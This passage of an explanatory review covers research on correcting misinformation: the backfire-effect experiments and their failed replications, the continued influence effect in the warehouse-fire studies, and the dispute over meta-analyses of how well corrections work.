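In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) tested corrections on students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. In autumn 2005, 130 students read a mock Associated Press report of a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq and spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For some students, chosen at random, the article included a correction reporting the CIA's conclusion that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons, and no programme to make them, when American troops invaded. The students then rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq had both the weapons and the programme just before the invasion, but that Saddam had hidden or destroyed the weapons in time.

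Among conservatives, 32% of those who had not read the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 64% of those who had. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. Accounts of the study often give the first figure as 34% instead of the published paper's 32%. The 34% matches a *Washington Post* report that appeared before the paper, which Nyhan quotes in *Corrections research in Washington Post*. This difference matters much less than the size of the group, which included only 33 conservatives. The percentages fit that total only if the 64% stands for seven or nine students.

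Nyhan and Reifler ran more experiments the following spring, with 197 students. The table shows how the correction in each experiment affected the side that the false claim suited.

| Claim | Side it suited | Effect of the correction on that side |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had banned weapons (2005) | Conservatives | Belief rose |
| Iraq had banned weapons (2006) | Conservatives | Belief fell |
| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue | Conservatives | Belief rose |
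| Bush banned stem cell research | Liberals | No significant change |
| The United States fought in Afghanistan to get a gas pipeline built | Liberals | No significant change |

The 2010 paper's abstract mentions four experiments, but Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, counts five. The additional experiment used the pipeline claim from Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*. It produced no significant results and appears only in a footnote of the 2010 paper. Backfire therefore occurred in two of the five experiments.

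The second Iraq experiment was meant to confirm the first, but this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that this might be because the Bush administration had begun to justify the war in other ways, because conservatives cared less about Iraq by 2006, or because the second experiment used a simpler article and question.

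The change of wording, which usually gets too little attention, may explain part of the difference in results. A student could accept that nobody had found any weapons and still agree with the first version, because it offered an explanation for their absence. The correction even mentioned that Saddam had decided to destroy chemical stockpiles, although that was in the 1990s. Nyhan and Reifler cite another team that treated belief in hidden weapons as an interpretation of the facts rather than a mistake about them. The second version didn't mention hiding or destroying weapons, and the backfire disappeared. But wording can't explain everything. The tax question was short and clear, and agreement among the 60 conservatives who answered it still rose from 36% to 67% with the correction.

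Nyhan and Reifler thought corrections backfired because people argued against them. A reader who looks for objections to an unwelcome fact, as Edwards and Smith found people do, may end up with more arguments for her old belief than she started with. Psychologists call this a worldview backfire effect because it depends on the correction threatening something the reader cares about. Nyhan and Reifler doubted that conservatives were just reacting to a news source they distrusted, since distrust should lead people to ignore a correction, not to believe the false claim more strongly. In the 2006 experiments, attributing the article to Fox News instead of the *New York Times* also made no detectable difference.

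The paper's conclusion was only that corrections can sometimes increase false beliefs in the group most likely to hold them. In 2021, Nyhan complained that people had often taken the paper to show that all corrections do harm, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs last, though the five experiments supported neither claim.

### The search on 52 issues

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, two American political scientists, read the 2010 paper as graduate students and expected to build on it by finding out which subjects made corrections backfire among liberals and which among conservatives. Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, report five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, including the kinds of polarized issue on which backfire seemed most likely. They found no correction that reliably caused it.

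In an interview with the journalism institute Poynter (2016), Wood and Porter described how hard they had tried to make corrections backfire. They ran experiments at the height of the presidential primaries, using controversial statements by controversial politicians. They corrected Hillary Clinton's talk of an "epidemic of gun violence", for example, with figures showing that such violence had fallen by half in 20 years. Some critics objected that Clinton had not literally said that violence was rising. Wood replied that he and Porter had separately tested corrections of literal falsehoods, and that people responded in the same way.

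Wood and Porter found one exception in an earlier version of the work, which covered 8,100 people and 36 issues. The correction about Iraq's weapons backfired when they used a convoluted survey question, but not when they used a simpler one. This supports the suspicion about wording. It also means that the first Iraq result was probably not just an accident of having so few conservatives, since a second team got a similar result in a much larger sample.

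Wood and Porter found that partisan bias affected how far people moved towards the facts. People were especially willing to accept a correction that contradicted the other side, but even an unwelcome correction moved them at least part of the way. Their policy preferences did not change, so a voter could learn that crime had fallen and still want the same laws as before.

Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Processing political misinformation*, found a similar split among people with a strong reason to dispute the corrections. In November 2015, they showed 1,776 Americans four false and four true statements that Donald Trump had made while campaigning, then explained which were false and why. Republicans who supported Trump believed the false statements less after the corrections, but were no less likely to say they would vote for him. So voters who seem to have ignored a correction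 may have accepted it and decided that it doesn't matter much.

Nyhan and Reifler accepted the new evidence quickly. Nyhan was chairing the conference panel to which Wood and Porter submitted their paper. He accepted it, sent them notes and publicized it. The four then studied a claim Trump made about crime and found that a correction reduced false beliefs among both candidates' supporters. In his 2021 article, Nyhan writes that backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice" and looks for other reasons why false beliefs last.

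### Does repeating a claim strengthen it?

Psychologists have proposed a second kind of backfire, the familiarity backfire effect, which does not depend on political loyalty. A correction usually has to repeat the false claim, and repetition makes claims seem truer (the illusory truth effect). A reader who learns that a vaccine does *not* cause some illness may later forget the "not" but still associate the vaccine with the illness. This backfire should grow with time, because people forget the details of a correction faster than they lose the feeling of having heard the claim before. It should also be strongest in older people, whose memory for such details is weaker, and for claims the reader had not heard before the correction.

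The best-known evidence comes from an unpublished 2007 manuscript by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz. The full text is unavailable, and *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) describes the study from a summary by one of the manuscript's authors. The researchers reported showing people a flyer that listed "myths" and "facts" about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, these people remembered many of the myths as facts, and they had a less favourable view of the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer. Handbooks on debunking then advised writers to avoid repeating a myth when correcting it.

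Later tests went against this advice. Another team used the same flyer and measured people's beliefs a week later. The flyer reduced false beliefs, and did so more than a version that gave the facts without the myths. In another experiment, older adults still believed corrected claims less after three weeks than they had at the start.

A vaccine study published in 2017 seemed to give firmer support to familiarity backfire. Pluviano and colleagues gave 120 people in Italy and Britain different kinds of material about childhood vaccines. After a week, those who had read a list of myths and facts believed more strongly in side effects and in a link with autism, and were less willing to vaccinate, than those who had read about something else. A second study, of 60 parents, also found stronger false beliefs.

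Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson repeated the experiment in 2023 with 380 people in Britain. They added a version that presented only the myths, labelled as myths, which should have been the most likely to backfire. They also asked seven questions on each topic, whereas Pluviano and colleagues had relied on one. No version increased false beliefs or reluctance to vaccinate, immediately or a week later. The list of myths and facts reduced concern about side effects and belief in the autism link straight after reading, although the benefit was less certain after a week. There was also no backfire among parents or among the third of participants most wary of vaccines.

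The groups were too small to detect slight effects, and participants may have been less hesitant about vaccines than those in the original study. But Pluviano and colleagues had reported fairly large effects, and the new results showed no sign of them.

A correction could still do harm by introducing people to a false claim. Most readers have already heard the claim that vaccines cause autism, so another mention adds little familiarity, but the first mention of an obscure rumour adds a lot. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick tested this with 1,718 people, using little-known claims labelled "true" or "false" without any explanation that people could remember later. A small backfire effect appeared in the first of their three experiments but not in the other two, and the combined results were strong evidence against it.

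### Denials that arouse suspicion

Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, studied an even less promising kind of correction: denying a claim the reader has never heard. In three experiments, 1,156 people read invented news reports. In one report, a Tokyo football club left its star winger out of an important match. Some readers learned only that he was out, while others also read that this was not because of a failed drug test. A reader with no other explanation might well start to wonder about drugs.

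In the first experiment, participants answered open questions, such as what would make a good headline. The denial did not significantly increase the number of answers that blamed drugs or the equivalent cause in the other stories. The second experiment used rating scales and tested half the participants after a week. A denial made participants who answered immediately less likely to accept the denied cause, but made no difference to those who answered a week later.

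For the third experiment, Prike and colleagues picked two denials that people found suspicious, including a city spokesperson's statement that a stadium had not caused a budget deficit. After reading these denials, people blamed the denied cause more in their written answers. One participant reasoned that the sports arena probably was the cause because officials said it was not. On the rating scales, however, the denials made no significant difference.

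Prike and colleagues urge caution about the written answers. Hardly anyone mentions a stadium if the report doesn't, so the score starts near zero and can only go up. The result also rests on two suspicious stories, which differed from the others in more than how much people trusted the denial. Still, such a denial could plausibly backfire, and Prike and colleagues suggest that the reaction could be entirely rational.

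Bayes' rule shows how a denial can make a claim more believable. Suppose that if a city's stadium caused a deficit, the city would deny it 60% of the time, but if the stadium wasn't to blame, the city would issue a denial only 30% of the time, because reporters would seldom ask. A denial is twice as likely in the first case, so it should double a reader's odds that the stadium is to blame. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of that (odds of 1 to 4) should now think there is a 33% chance (1 to 2). She has considered why the city felt the need to speak, rather than ignoring the correction or confusing it with the claim.

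This differs from the two classic kinds of backfire because it can happen even when the reader has forgotten nothing and isn't defending her politics, although politics may well influence whom she distrusts. It hardly applies to an independent fact-checker, unless readers believe the fact-checker has a stake in the answer.

### Answers that wobble

Several teams found backfire even though it is rare, partly because people's answers to the same question vary from day to day. A woman whose belief in a claim is always 6 out of 10 might be equally likely to answer 5, 6 or 7 on any given day. She would then have a one in nine chance of answering 5 the first time and 7 the second. If she read a correction in between, it would seem to have backfired, although it had no effect on her. She is just as likely to answer 7 and then 5, in which case the correction would seem to have worked.

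In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues measured how often corrections backfire. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 Americans, participants rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, then rated them again three weeks later. One claim was that Marmite, the British yeast spread, is made mainly of meat. Half the participants read a short correction after each false claim, and the rest read none. The researchers counted a rise of two or more points as a possible backfire, because someone who hesitates between 7 and 8 could easily move by one.

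| | Ratings that rose by two or more points, with a correction | Without a correction |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 12.7% | 24.0% |
| Second experiment | 14.1% | 24.8% |

Roughly one belief rating in eight rose in the corrected group, which could be mistaken for backfire, but such rises were nearly twice as common among people who had read no correction. Some of the rises in the uncorrected group were probably real, since seeing a claim once made people believe it slightly more the next time. Rises were not significantly more common with a correction than without one for any of the 21 claims. The nearest thing to backfire was the Marmite claim. In the second experiment, people who had read the correction believed this claim more three weeks later than the other group had when they first saw it. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the number of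 claims they had tested.

The vaccine replication shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Straight after reading, 20% of the comparison group had become more worried about vaccines, although they had read only general advice on safer health care. The figure was 5% among people who had read the myths and facts.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues then asked why belief rose after a correction more often for some claims than for others. They measured how reliable each claim's ratings were, meaning how closely people's first and second ratings agreed when they had read no correction. The less reliable the ratings, the more often belief in the claim rose after a correction. The correlations were −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second, so reliability accounted for 37% and 53% of the variation between claims. Belief did not rise more often for claims that people considered important or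 had believed strongly, although the theory of worldview backfire predicts that it would.

Belief rose after a correction more often when the claim was new to people. This may be familiarity backfire, or it may reflect unreliable measurement, since people also gave the least consistent answers about new claims, presumably because they had no settled opinion. The experiments could not properly separate the two explanations. Low reliability is not always a fault in the question, because someone who has never thought about Marmite, for example, may not have a steady belief to measure.

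Nyhan and Reifler's 2010 study compared two groups of students once instead of questioning the same students twice, so unsteady answers would affect its results somewhat differently. They affect both groups equally and tend to cancel out if the groups are large, but when only a few dozen people each answer a single question, they can leave a big difference by chance. An earlier review by Swire-Thompson and two colleagues fits this explanation. It examined 72 measures of belief from 31 studies. Half of the measures used a single question, and these produced 81% of the reported backfire effects. The review also found that worldview backfire had appeared only in subgroups, which differed from one study to the next.

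### What a defender of backfire can still claim

The comparison with an uncorrected group shows that corrections do not increase belief overall, but it can't rule out that they do for some people. If a correction prevented most chance rises in belief ratings but strengthened the belief of three people in every hundred, the corrected group would still show fewer rises than the uncorrected group, and nobody could identify those three. Identifying them would take many ratings of the same belief from each person, before and after the correction.

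The people most likely to argue back may also be missing from these studies. Most participants were students or people who answer online surveys for money, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues did not seek out committed conspiracy theorists. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson looked at the tenth of their participants who were most opposed to vaccines and found no backfire, but this group had fewer than ten people for each kind of message. In the second Iraq experiment, the correction failed among the eight conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important problem, and the estimate was in the direction of backfire.

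Porter suggests that the Iraq war may have been an almost unique case because it aroused intense feeling for years under a very partisan government. The original finding could then still hold for Iraq, but anyone defending it would need to predict on which issue corrections would backfire next. Wood and Porter tried to do that with 52 issues.

There is better evidence for backfire in people's feelings about politicians. Swire and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people came to like their preferred candidate more after reading bad things about them. This is different from believing a false claim more strongly, and one can happen without the other. A voter might accept that her candidate said something untrue, resent the people who pointed it out and support the candidate more warmly than before.

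The most plausible remaining case of backfire is a denial from someone readers distrust, and there it is better to have someone else make the correction than to stay silent. It can make sense to leave a false story alone, for instance when hardly anyone has seen it and a correction would give its author publicity. But the risk that a correction will make readers believe the story more is seldom a good reason to do so.

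## Why does a corrected story go on influencing people's reasoning?

People who remember that a claim turned out to be false often go on using it to explain other things. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Unlike backfire, it usually leaves the correction doing some good, but less than it should. The best-supported explanation is that a correction removes part of people's understanding of an event without replacing it, so they fall back on the original story. They may also fail to think of the correction when they need it, distrust whoever issued it, or wonder why anyone made the claim. Most of the evidence comes from invented events in which readers have no political stake, so confirmation bias can't be the whole cause.

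### The warehouse fire

The best-known experiment uses a text that the psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow published in 1988. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave versions of it to 61 students at the University of Michigan. The students read 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. In the fourth message, a fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet's wiring started the fire. In the fifth, a police investigator passes on reports that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. The next few messages describe thick, oily smoke, explosions, and toxic fumes that put two firefighters in hospital. In the eleventh, the same investigator says the closet had actually been empty.

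The students then wrote down what they remembered and said what was responsible for the fire. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, they answered ten questions about facts in the messages and ten that required them to draw conclusions, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" Finally, the researchers asked whether they had noticed any corrections. A coder who did not know which version each student had read counted the answers that fitted the false story. An answer counted if it mentioned the paint or gas, blamed the closet without saying it was empty, or blamed carelessness.

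Students who read the correction gave an average of 3.40 such answers, hardly fewer than the 3.88 among students who read the claim with no correction, even though 80% of the corrected group remembered the correction. A student could therefore report that the closet was empty and still blame burning paint for the fumes.

This is less contradictory than it sounds. When asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students named the paint and gas. The false detail mostly turned up in answers to side questions about smoke, fumes and explosions. The messages offered little else to explain these, since a warehouse full of envelopes wouldn't obviously explode. The scoring was also generous. In a later version of the experiment, reported in *The Implications of Corrections* (Bush, Johnson and Seifert, 1994), the answer "They thought oil and paint cans" counted as continued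 influence, although the student may only have been reporting what the police once believed.

### How much influence remains?

A common rule of thumb is that a plain correction roughly halves people's reliance on a false claim. *Can you believe it?* (Ecker and Antonio, 2021) bases this figure on three earlier studies, and the experiment by Bush and colleagues fits it well. Students in that experiment gave an average of 4.05 answers that fitted the false story when nobody corrected it, and 2.16 after a plain correction. Students who had never read about paint or gas still gave 0.70, so the correction removed a little over half of the claim's influence.

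Other experiments fit the rule badly. The correction reduced such answers by only 12% in Johnson and Seifert's first experiment and 4% in their second. In one of Ecker and Antonio's experiments, corrections did not reduce reliance at all. A half is a reasonable guess for a plain correction, but any particular correction could have a much smaller effect.

The original warehouse results probably overstate the effect. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. Participants answered six questions by dividing ten points among four answers, one of which fitted the false story. Those who had read the claim and its correction gave the fitting answers 21.7 points in total, compared with 15.8 from those who had never read the claim. An even split would have given those answers 15, so the second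 group barely favoured them. The difference between the groups was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the version that Johnson and Seifert published in 1994. With so few participants, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

Laurent and colleagues also describe two online experiments from 2019 that found no difference between people who read the claim and its correction and people who read only the correction. But the correction mentioned paint and gas, so both groups had read about them. Psychologists have run large replications across many laboratories for other classic findings, but apparently not for this one.

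The effect is also less reliable when the false claim concerns a person's character. In *Did he or didn't he?* (2025), participants read 27 statements about a man called John. One version included a claim that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife, and the researchers later withdrew this claim for some participants. The three experiments gave mixed evidence of continued influence. One possible reason is that people can form an impression of John without the affair, but they need a cause to explain an event such as an explosion.

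### A gap in the explanation

As people read about an event, they build a mental model of what happened and why. The paint and gas link the short circuit to the smoke, the explosions and the fumes. If the closet was empty, those links disappear. On this view, a false detail should persist only if it explained something, and a correction should work better if it supplies another cause.

Johnson and Seifert tested whether having paint and gas in mind was enough to influence people's reasoning. Some students read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. 80% of them remembered what the shop sold, but they gave an average of only 1.13 answers that fitted the false story.

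In a second experiment, with 81 students, some corrections came with another possible cause: firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums in the storage hall. The table gives the average number of answers or mentions per student.

| What students read | Answers that fitted the paint-and-gas story | Answers that suggested arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
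| Claim, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Claim, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Claim, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson, paint and gas never mentioned | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

Students who had read the false claim but were given arson as an explanation reasoned almost like students who had never read the claim. But they still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as everyone else who had read about them (last column). Those counts include the free recall test, so some mentions may be memories of the text.

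As well as keeping conclusions they had already reached, people build new explanations on a claim after being told it is false. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, found that the claim still influenced conclusions that students could have drawn only after the correction.

### Failing to think of the correction

A rival theory is that both the claim and the correction stay in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort. Continued influence would then be stronger when the claim is familiar and weaker when people remember the correction well, and earlier studies have found both patterns. The high recall rates in the warehouse experiments don't rule out this theory, because someone may remember the correction when asked about corrections but not when asked about smoke.

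In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) investigated whether a corrected claim's continuing influence arises when people read a story or when they answer questions about it. They gave 435 people in Britain a report about a waterworks that had shut because of dead fish in the river. In the report, one man said that a pharmaceutical company had dumped toxic waste, and another later said that there was no evidence of this. The researchers described each man either as a journalist who had reported accurately in the past or as a blogger who had spread falsehoods. Half the participants read each description before the man's statement. The rest read it only after the statement and a set of questions about how they understood the situation. Everyone rated their agreement with the original claim 45 minutes later.

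When people knew about the sources in advance, a credible accuser increased the claim's continued influence and a credible corrector reduced it by a similar amount. Descriptions of the sources that came late made no difference, which suggests that people don't weigh up the sources when they answer. People whose understanding still fitted the claim just after the correction also tended to agree with it more at the end (a correlation of 0.57).

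Hey and colleagues consider this strong support for the mental-model theory. It suggests that much of the effect arises while people read, but the experiment didn't test whether a missing explanation was the reason. Participants who read the descriptions late may also simply have forgotten them. The researchers think this unlikely but can't rule it out. The correlation is weaker evidence, since both sets of questions were about the same event.

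The two theories can also both be right. Among people who knew about the sources in advance, understanding before the correction predicted their final answers even when the researchers controlled for their understanding after it. These people seem to have remembered the old version of the story alongside the new one, so it could still come to mind.

An eye-tracking experiment on reminders fits this combination. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, had 74 Australian students read 12 news stories, such as one about a fire supposedly lit on purpose. In some versions, a second passage blamed lightning instead. In others, it also reminded readers of the arson report and said the authorities had ruled out arson.

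| Second passage | Remembered the original cause | Remembered that the cause had changed | Reliance on the original cause (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73% | – | 0.70 |
| New cause | 53% | 32% | 0.55 |
| New cause and reminder | 65% | 53% | 0.49 |

The reminder made people remember the false cause better but rely on it less. If familiarity alone explained the claim's continued influence, the reminder should have made them rely on it more. The reminder may have helped readers notice the conflict and revise their mental model, or helped them recall the correction later. Better readers benefited more from corrections, while working memory, the capacity to hold and process information over short periods, made no detectable difference.

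### Discomfort and distrust

Susmann and Wegener proposed another reason in 2021: people feel uncomfortable when a correction takes away something they believed, and dismiss the correction to relieve the discomfort. They reported that people who felt more discomfort relied more on the false claim, and that changing how people interpreted the feeling changed how much they relied on the claim. This theory is hard to separate from the idea that a correction leaves a gap in people's explanation of events, because supplying another cause would both fill the gap and relieve the discomfort.

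Distrust is easier to test, because researchers can vary who issues the correction. In Ecker and Antonio's first experiment, 53 students read news stories with corrections from sources that differed in expertise and trustworthiness. Without a correction, reliance on the false claim averaged 5.31 on a scale from 0 to 10. It fell to between 4.33 and 4.55 when the source was trustworthy, but stayed above 5 when the source was untrustworthy, regardless of expertise. Expertise may matter so little because, as earlier research found, readers who doubt a correction mostly suspect a cover-up rather than an honest mistake.

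The second experiment, with 68 students, did not reproduce the result. Reliance was 4.93 without a correction, 5.24 after one from a trustworthy source and 5.88 after one from an untrustworthy source. Ecker and Antonio suspect their procedure was the reason. They had asked students to rate the credibility of every message as they read it, which may have made the students unusually suspicious of corrections.

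Distrust of the correction can't fully explain why students kept relying on the claim. In 23 cases, a student gave a trustworthy source's correction the highest possible rating, yet reliance on the claim still averaged 4.83, compared with 3.13 among students who had never read it. The group is small, and some of these students may find everything credible, including the original claim.

### "Then why did you mention it?"

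Bush and colleagues looked for an explanation in how readers interpret what writers tell them. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, listeners assume that speakers say only what is relevant and what they have good reason to believe. A correction conflicts with this assumption because it shows that somebody said something without good reason. Readers may try to reconcile the two statements by deciding that the paint must have had something to do with the fire after all.

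If so, a correction should work better when it explains how the mistake came about. Bush and colleagues told some students that the warehouse had been expecting a delivery of paint and gas, but a truckers' strike had stopped it. They told others that the cans in the closet had really held coffee and soda. The two groups averaged 1.74 and 1.85 answers that fitted the false story, compared with 2.16 after the plain correction. Another group read a more emphatic denial, that nobody had ever stored paint or gas anywhere on the premises. That group averaged 3.16, though the difference from the plain correction could be due to chance.

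Bush and colleagues found that the two explained corrections together worked significantly better than the two unexplained ones. Most of that advantage came from the poor performance of one unexplained correction, the emphatic denial. Compared with the plain correction alone, explaining the mistake reduced the average number of answers that relied on the false story by only 0.3 or 0.4. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that emphatic denial doesn't help than that an explanation does.

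### When continued influence is reasonable

A careful reader should sometimes continue to be influenced by a corrected story. If a reliable newspaper accuses a company and an unreliable blogger denies it, the denial should not cancel the accusation. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect*, argue that continued influence is rational when the source of the correction is less credible than the source of the claim. Bayes' rule supports the same conclusion, since weak evidence should not cancel strong evidence. In the 2026 experiment, the difference between people's responses to credible and less credible sources was in the direction this reasoning recommends.

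Readers of the warehouse messages also have some reason to doubt the correction. Burning paint and gas would be expected to produce oily smoke and explosions, and an empty closet doesn't mean there was no paint elsewhere in the building. But the emphatic denial, which ruled out paint elsewhere, didn't help. Someone defending these doubts as reasonable could answer that such insistence is itself suspicious, as some readers of the stadium denial found it. That is harder to believe when the denial comes from a police investigator with no apparent reason to lie. Some of Ecker and Antonio's students also kept using a claim after giving its correction the highest rating for credibility, which a rational reader would not need to do.

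### What makes a correction work better

Supplying another cause has the best support. In Johnson and Seifert's second experiment, it cut answers that fitted the false story by 40%, compared with 4% for a plain correction. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, a new cause reduced reliance on the false story by 21%, and a new cause with a reminder reduced it by 30%. These last two figures probably understate the benefit, because many people would agree that the government should spend more on preventing arson even if they had never read about this fire, and the experiment had no comparison group who hadn't read about it.

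Fact-checkers often have no other cause to offer. They may be able to show that a story is false without knowing what really happened, and if the story was wholly invented, nothing happened. They may still be able to explain why the story exists, for example by showing that a website made it up to earn advertising money. This would both fill a gap and explain the mistake, although the warehouse experiments didn't test it.

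Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang found in 2010 that warning readers about the continued influence effect before they read a story reduced the effect. A vaguer warning that the media don't always check facts did less. Giving readers both the specific warning and another cause for the event reduced the effect further but did not eliminate it. A warning given after people have read the claim seems to do little good, which again suggests that the damage happens during reading. Most readers of fake news get no advance warning because nobody has checked the story yet.

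Detailed refutations also tend to work better than bare denials. Ecker and Antonio think this partly explains their weak results, since their corrections gave no context or supporting arguments. A trustworthy source lowered people's reliance on the corrected story by at most 18% in their first experiment and not at all in their second, so trust alone can't make up for a lack of detail.

### Is the effect larger for stories that suit people?

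People rely more on a false claim when it suits them, but a correction may reduce their reliance about as much as it reduces other people's. In a 2014 study by Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, Australians read a report of a robbery that first identified the suspects as Aboriginal and later withdrew this detail. More prejudiced readers relied more on the detail, but the correction worked as well on them as on other readers.

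The evidence is mixed on whether partisanship affects how well corrections work. A 2019 study by Ecker and Ang found that it did among Australian students. In 2021, Ecker, Sze and Andreotta tested more than 400 American partisans, using a false claim that politicians of one party were more likely to embezzle money. Partisans relied more on the claim when it was about the other party, but the correction was equally effective for everyone.

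That result is easy to mistake for resistance to correction. If a partisan's reliance on a false claim starts at 6 out of 10 and her opponent's at 4, and a correction lowers each by two points, she ends at 4 and he ends at 2. She then relies on the claim twice as much as he does, although the correction reduced their reliance equally.

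## How much do fact-checks achieve, and why do false beliefs survive them?

Reading a correction removes very roughly half of a false claim's influence on the reader. But few people who believe a false story see the fact-check, and the effect often fades for those who do. Politicians may also keep repeating the claim. False beliefs can therefore last for years after journalists have disproved them. Nyhan cites a 2015 poll in which 42% of Americans still believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

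### The size of the effect

Published estimates of the average effect of corrections range from very large to almost zero. At the high end, Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, pooled 52 samples with 6,878 people. Corrections reduced belief by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, which left the average corrected person less convinced than roughly nine in ten of those who had read only the false claim. But corrected people were still 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations more convinced than people who had never read the claim. Corrections also had less effect when people had thought up their own reasons to believe the claim.

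Walter and Murphy's 2018 meta-analysis found a more moderate effect, a correlation of 0.35, or about 0.75 standard deviations. Corrections worked less well on political claims. Nyhan warns that averages like these may be too high because studies with positive results are more likely to be published, a problem known as publication bias.

Chan and Albarracín (2023) reported the most pessimistic result in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, which covered 60,861 people and false claims about science, such as the story that COVID-19 vaccines contained microchips. They concluded that attempts to debunk such claims "were, on average, not successful". The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero (−0.06 to 0.43).

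### How a correction that works can score zero

In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) traced this null result to how Chan and Albarracín had combined two measurements. The correction effect is how much less people believe a claim after a correction than they would with the claim alone. The persistence effect is how much more they believe it after the correction than if they had never read the claim. Chan and Albarracín gave the persistence effect a minus sign and averaged it with the correction effect.

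The warehouse experiment by Bush and colleagues provides both measurements, although it wasn't about science. Students who had never read about the paint and gas gave an average of 0.70 answers that fitted the false story. The average was 4.05 for students who had read the claim and 2.16 for those who had also read a plain correction.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correction effect | 4.05 − 2.16 | +1.89 |
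| Persistence effect with a minus sign | −(2.16 − 0.70) | −1.46 |
| Average of the two | (1.89 − 1.46) / 2 | about +0.2 |

The correction removed 56% of the claim's influence, but the average score is close to zero because this method gives a zero to any correction that removes exactly half of a claim's influence. Chan and Albarracín describe a negative score as a sign of backfire, but a correction that removes 40% of a claim's influence also scores below zero, even though it leaves people closer to the truth than they would be without it.

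The psychologist Joe Simmons made the same objection a few months earlier in *Meaningless Means #4* (2025), which compares the method to judging a diet. Someone who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five succeeded by five pounds and fell short by five, but nobody would average these and conclude that the diet did nothing.

The results are much more encouraging when the two measurements are separated. Chan and Albarracín estimate the correction effect at 0.39 standard deviations (0.28 to 0.50), which would leave the average corrected person less convinced than about 65% of uncorrected people. Using the same data and a model that allows for several results from one study, Simmons gets 0.48 for correction and 0.39 for persistence. If corrections reduce belief by about as much as they leave behind, they remove around half of a claim's influence. This is a rough estimate, because most experiments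 measured only one of the two effects, but it agrees with the usual rule of thumb for continued influence.

Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend the combined score. They say that debunking a claim means showing it to be false, not just reducing belief in it, so any belief that remains should count against the correction. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, and pooling them all gave the researchers more data to study which conditions help corrections work. They also found signs of publication bias in opposite directions. Weak effects seemed to be missing from both the studies of correction and the studies of persistence, but the pooled results looked more balanced.

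Publication bias is a good reason to suspect that 0.39 is too high. But the average doesn't become more meaningful when two biases cancel out on a graph. Simmons notes that the combined score leans positive largely because the collection contains more correction effects than persistence effects. If psychologists had run more studies of persistence, the same corrections would have scored worse.

Butler and colleagues found that 18 of 52 papers citing the 2023 result used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing against false claims about science. Chan and Albarracín checked the same papers and accepted only six of these cases, yet in their own table they mark at least 17 papers as claiming that corrections are ineffective. They rejected most of the others because those papers cited the "debunking effect" and not the "correction effect", a distinction few readers would have known.

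The average has also changed since 2023. Simmons reports that Chan and Albarracín found mistakes in how they had coded some results. The corrected average is 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.26), while papers written before the correction, including the preprint of Butler and colleagues' critique, give 0.19. Neither figure is reliably different from zero, and both combine correction with persistence. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the original result but found that the effect was significant with some other methods of averaging.

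Simmons advises against quoting any of these averages, including his own, because the experiments differ too much. Some individual effects were larger than three standard deviations in either direction, so a fact-checker can't use the average to predict how well a particular correction will work. The average is still evidence against the claim that corrections generally fail, and the main participants in the dispute seem to agree that this claim is wrong. Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, one of Butler's co-authors, both helped to write the statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, which appeared two weeks after the exchange. The statement concludes that debunking generally reduces false beliefs without eliminating them. It describes the evidence on whether health claims are easier to correct than political ones as mixed.

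Even the correct average may overstate how well fact-checks work, because participants in an experiment read what the researcher gives them. A 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and colleagues, as quoted in Chan and Albarracín's reply, found that the effect of fact-checking weakened and eventually became negligible as experiments came closer to real-world conditions.

### How long corrections last

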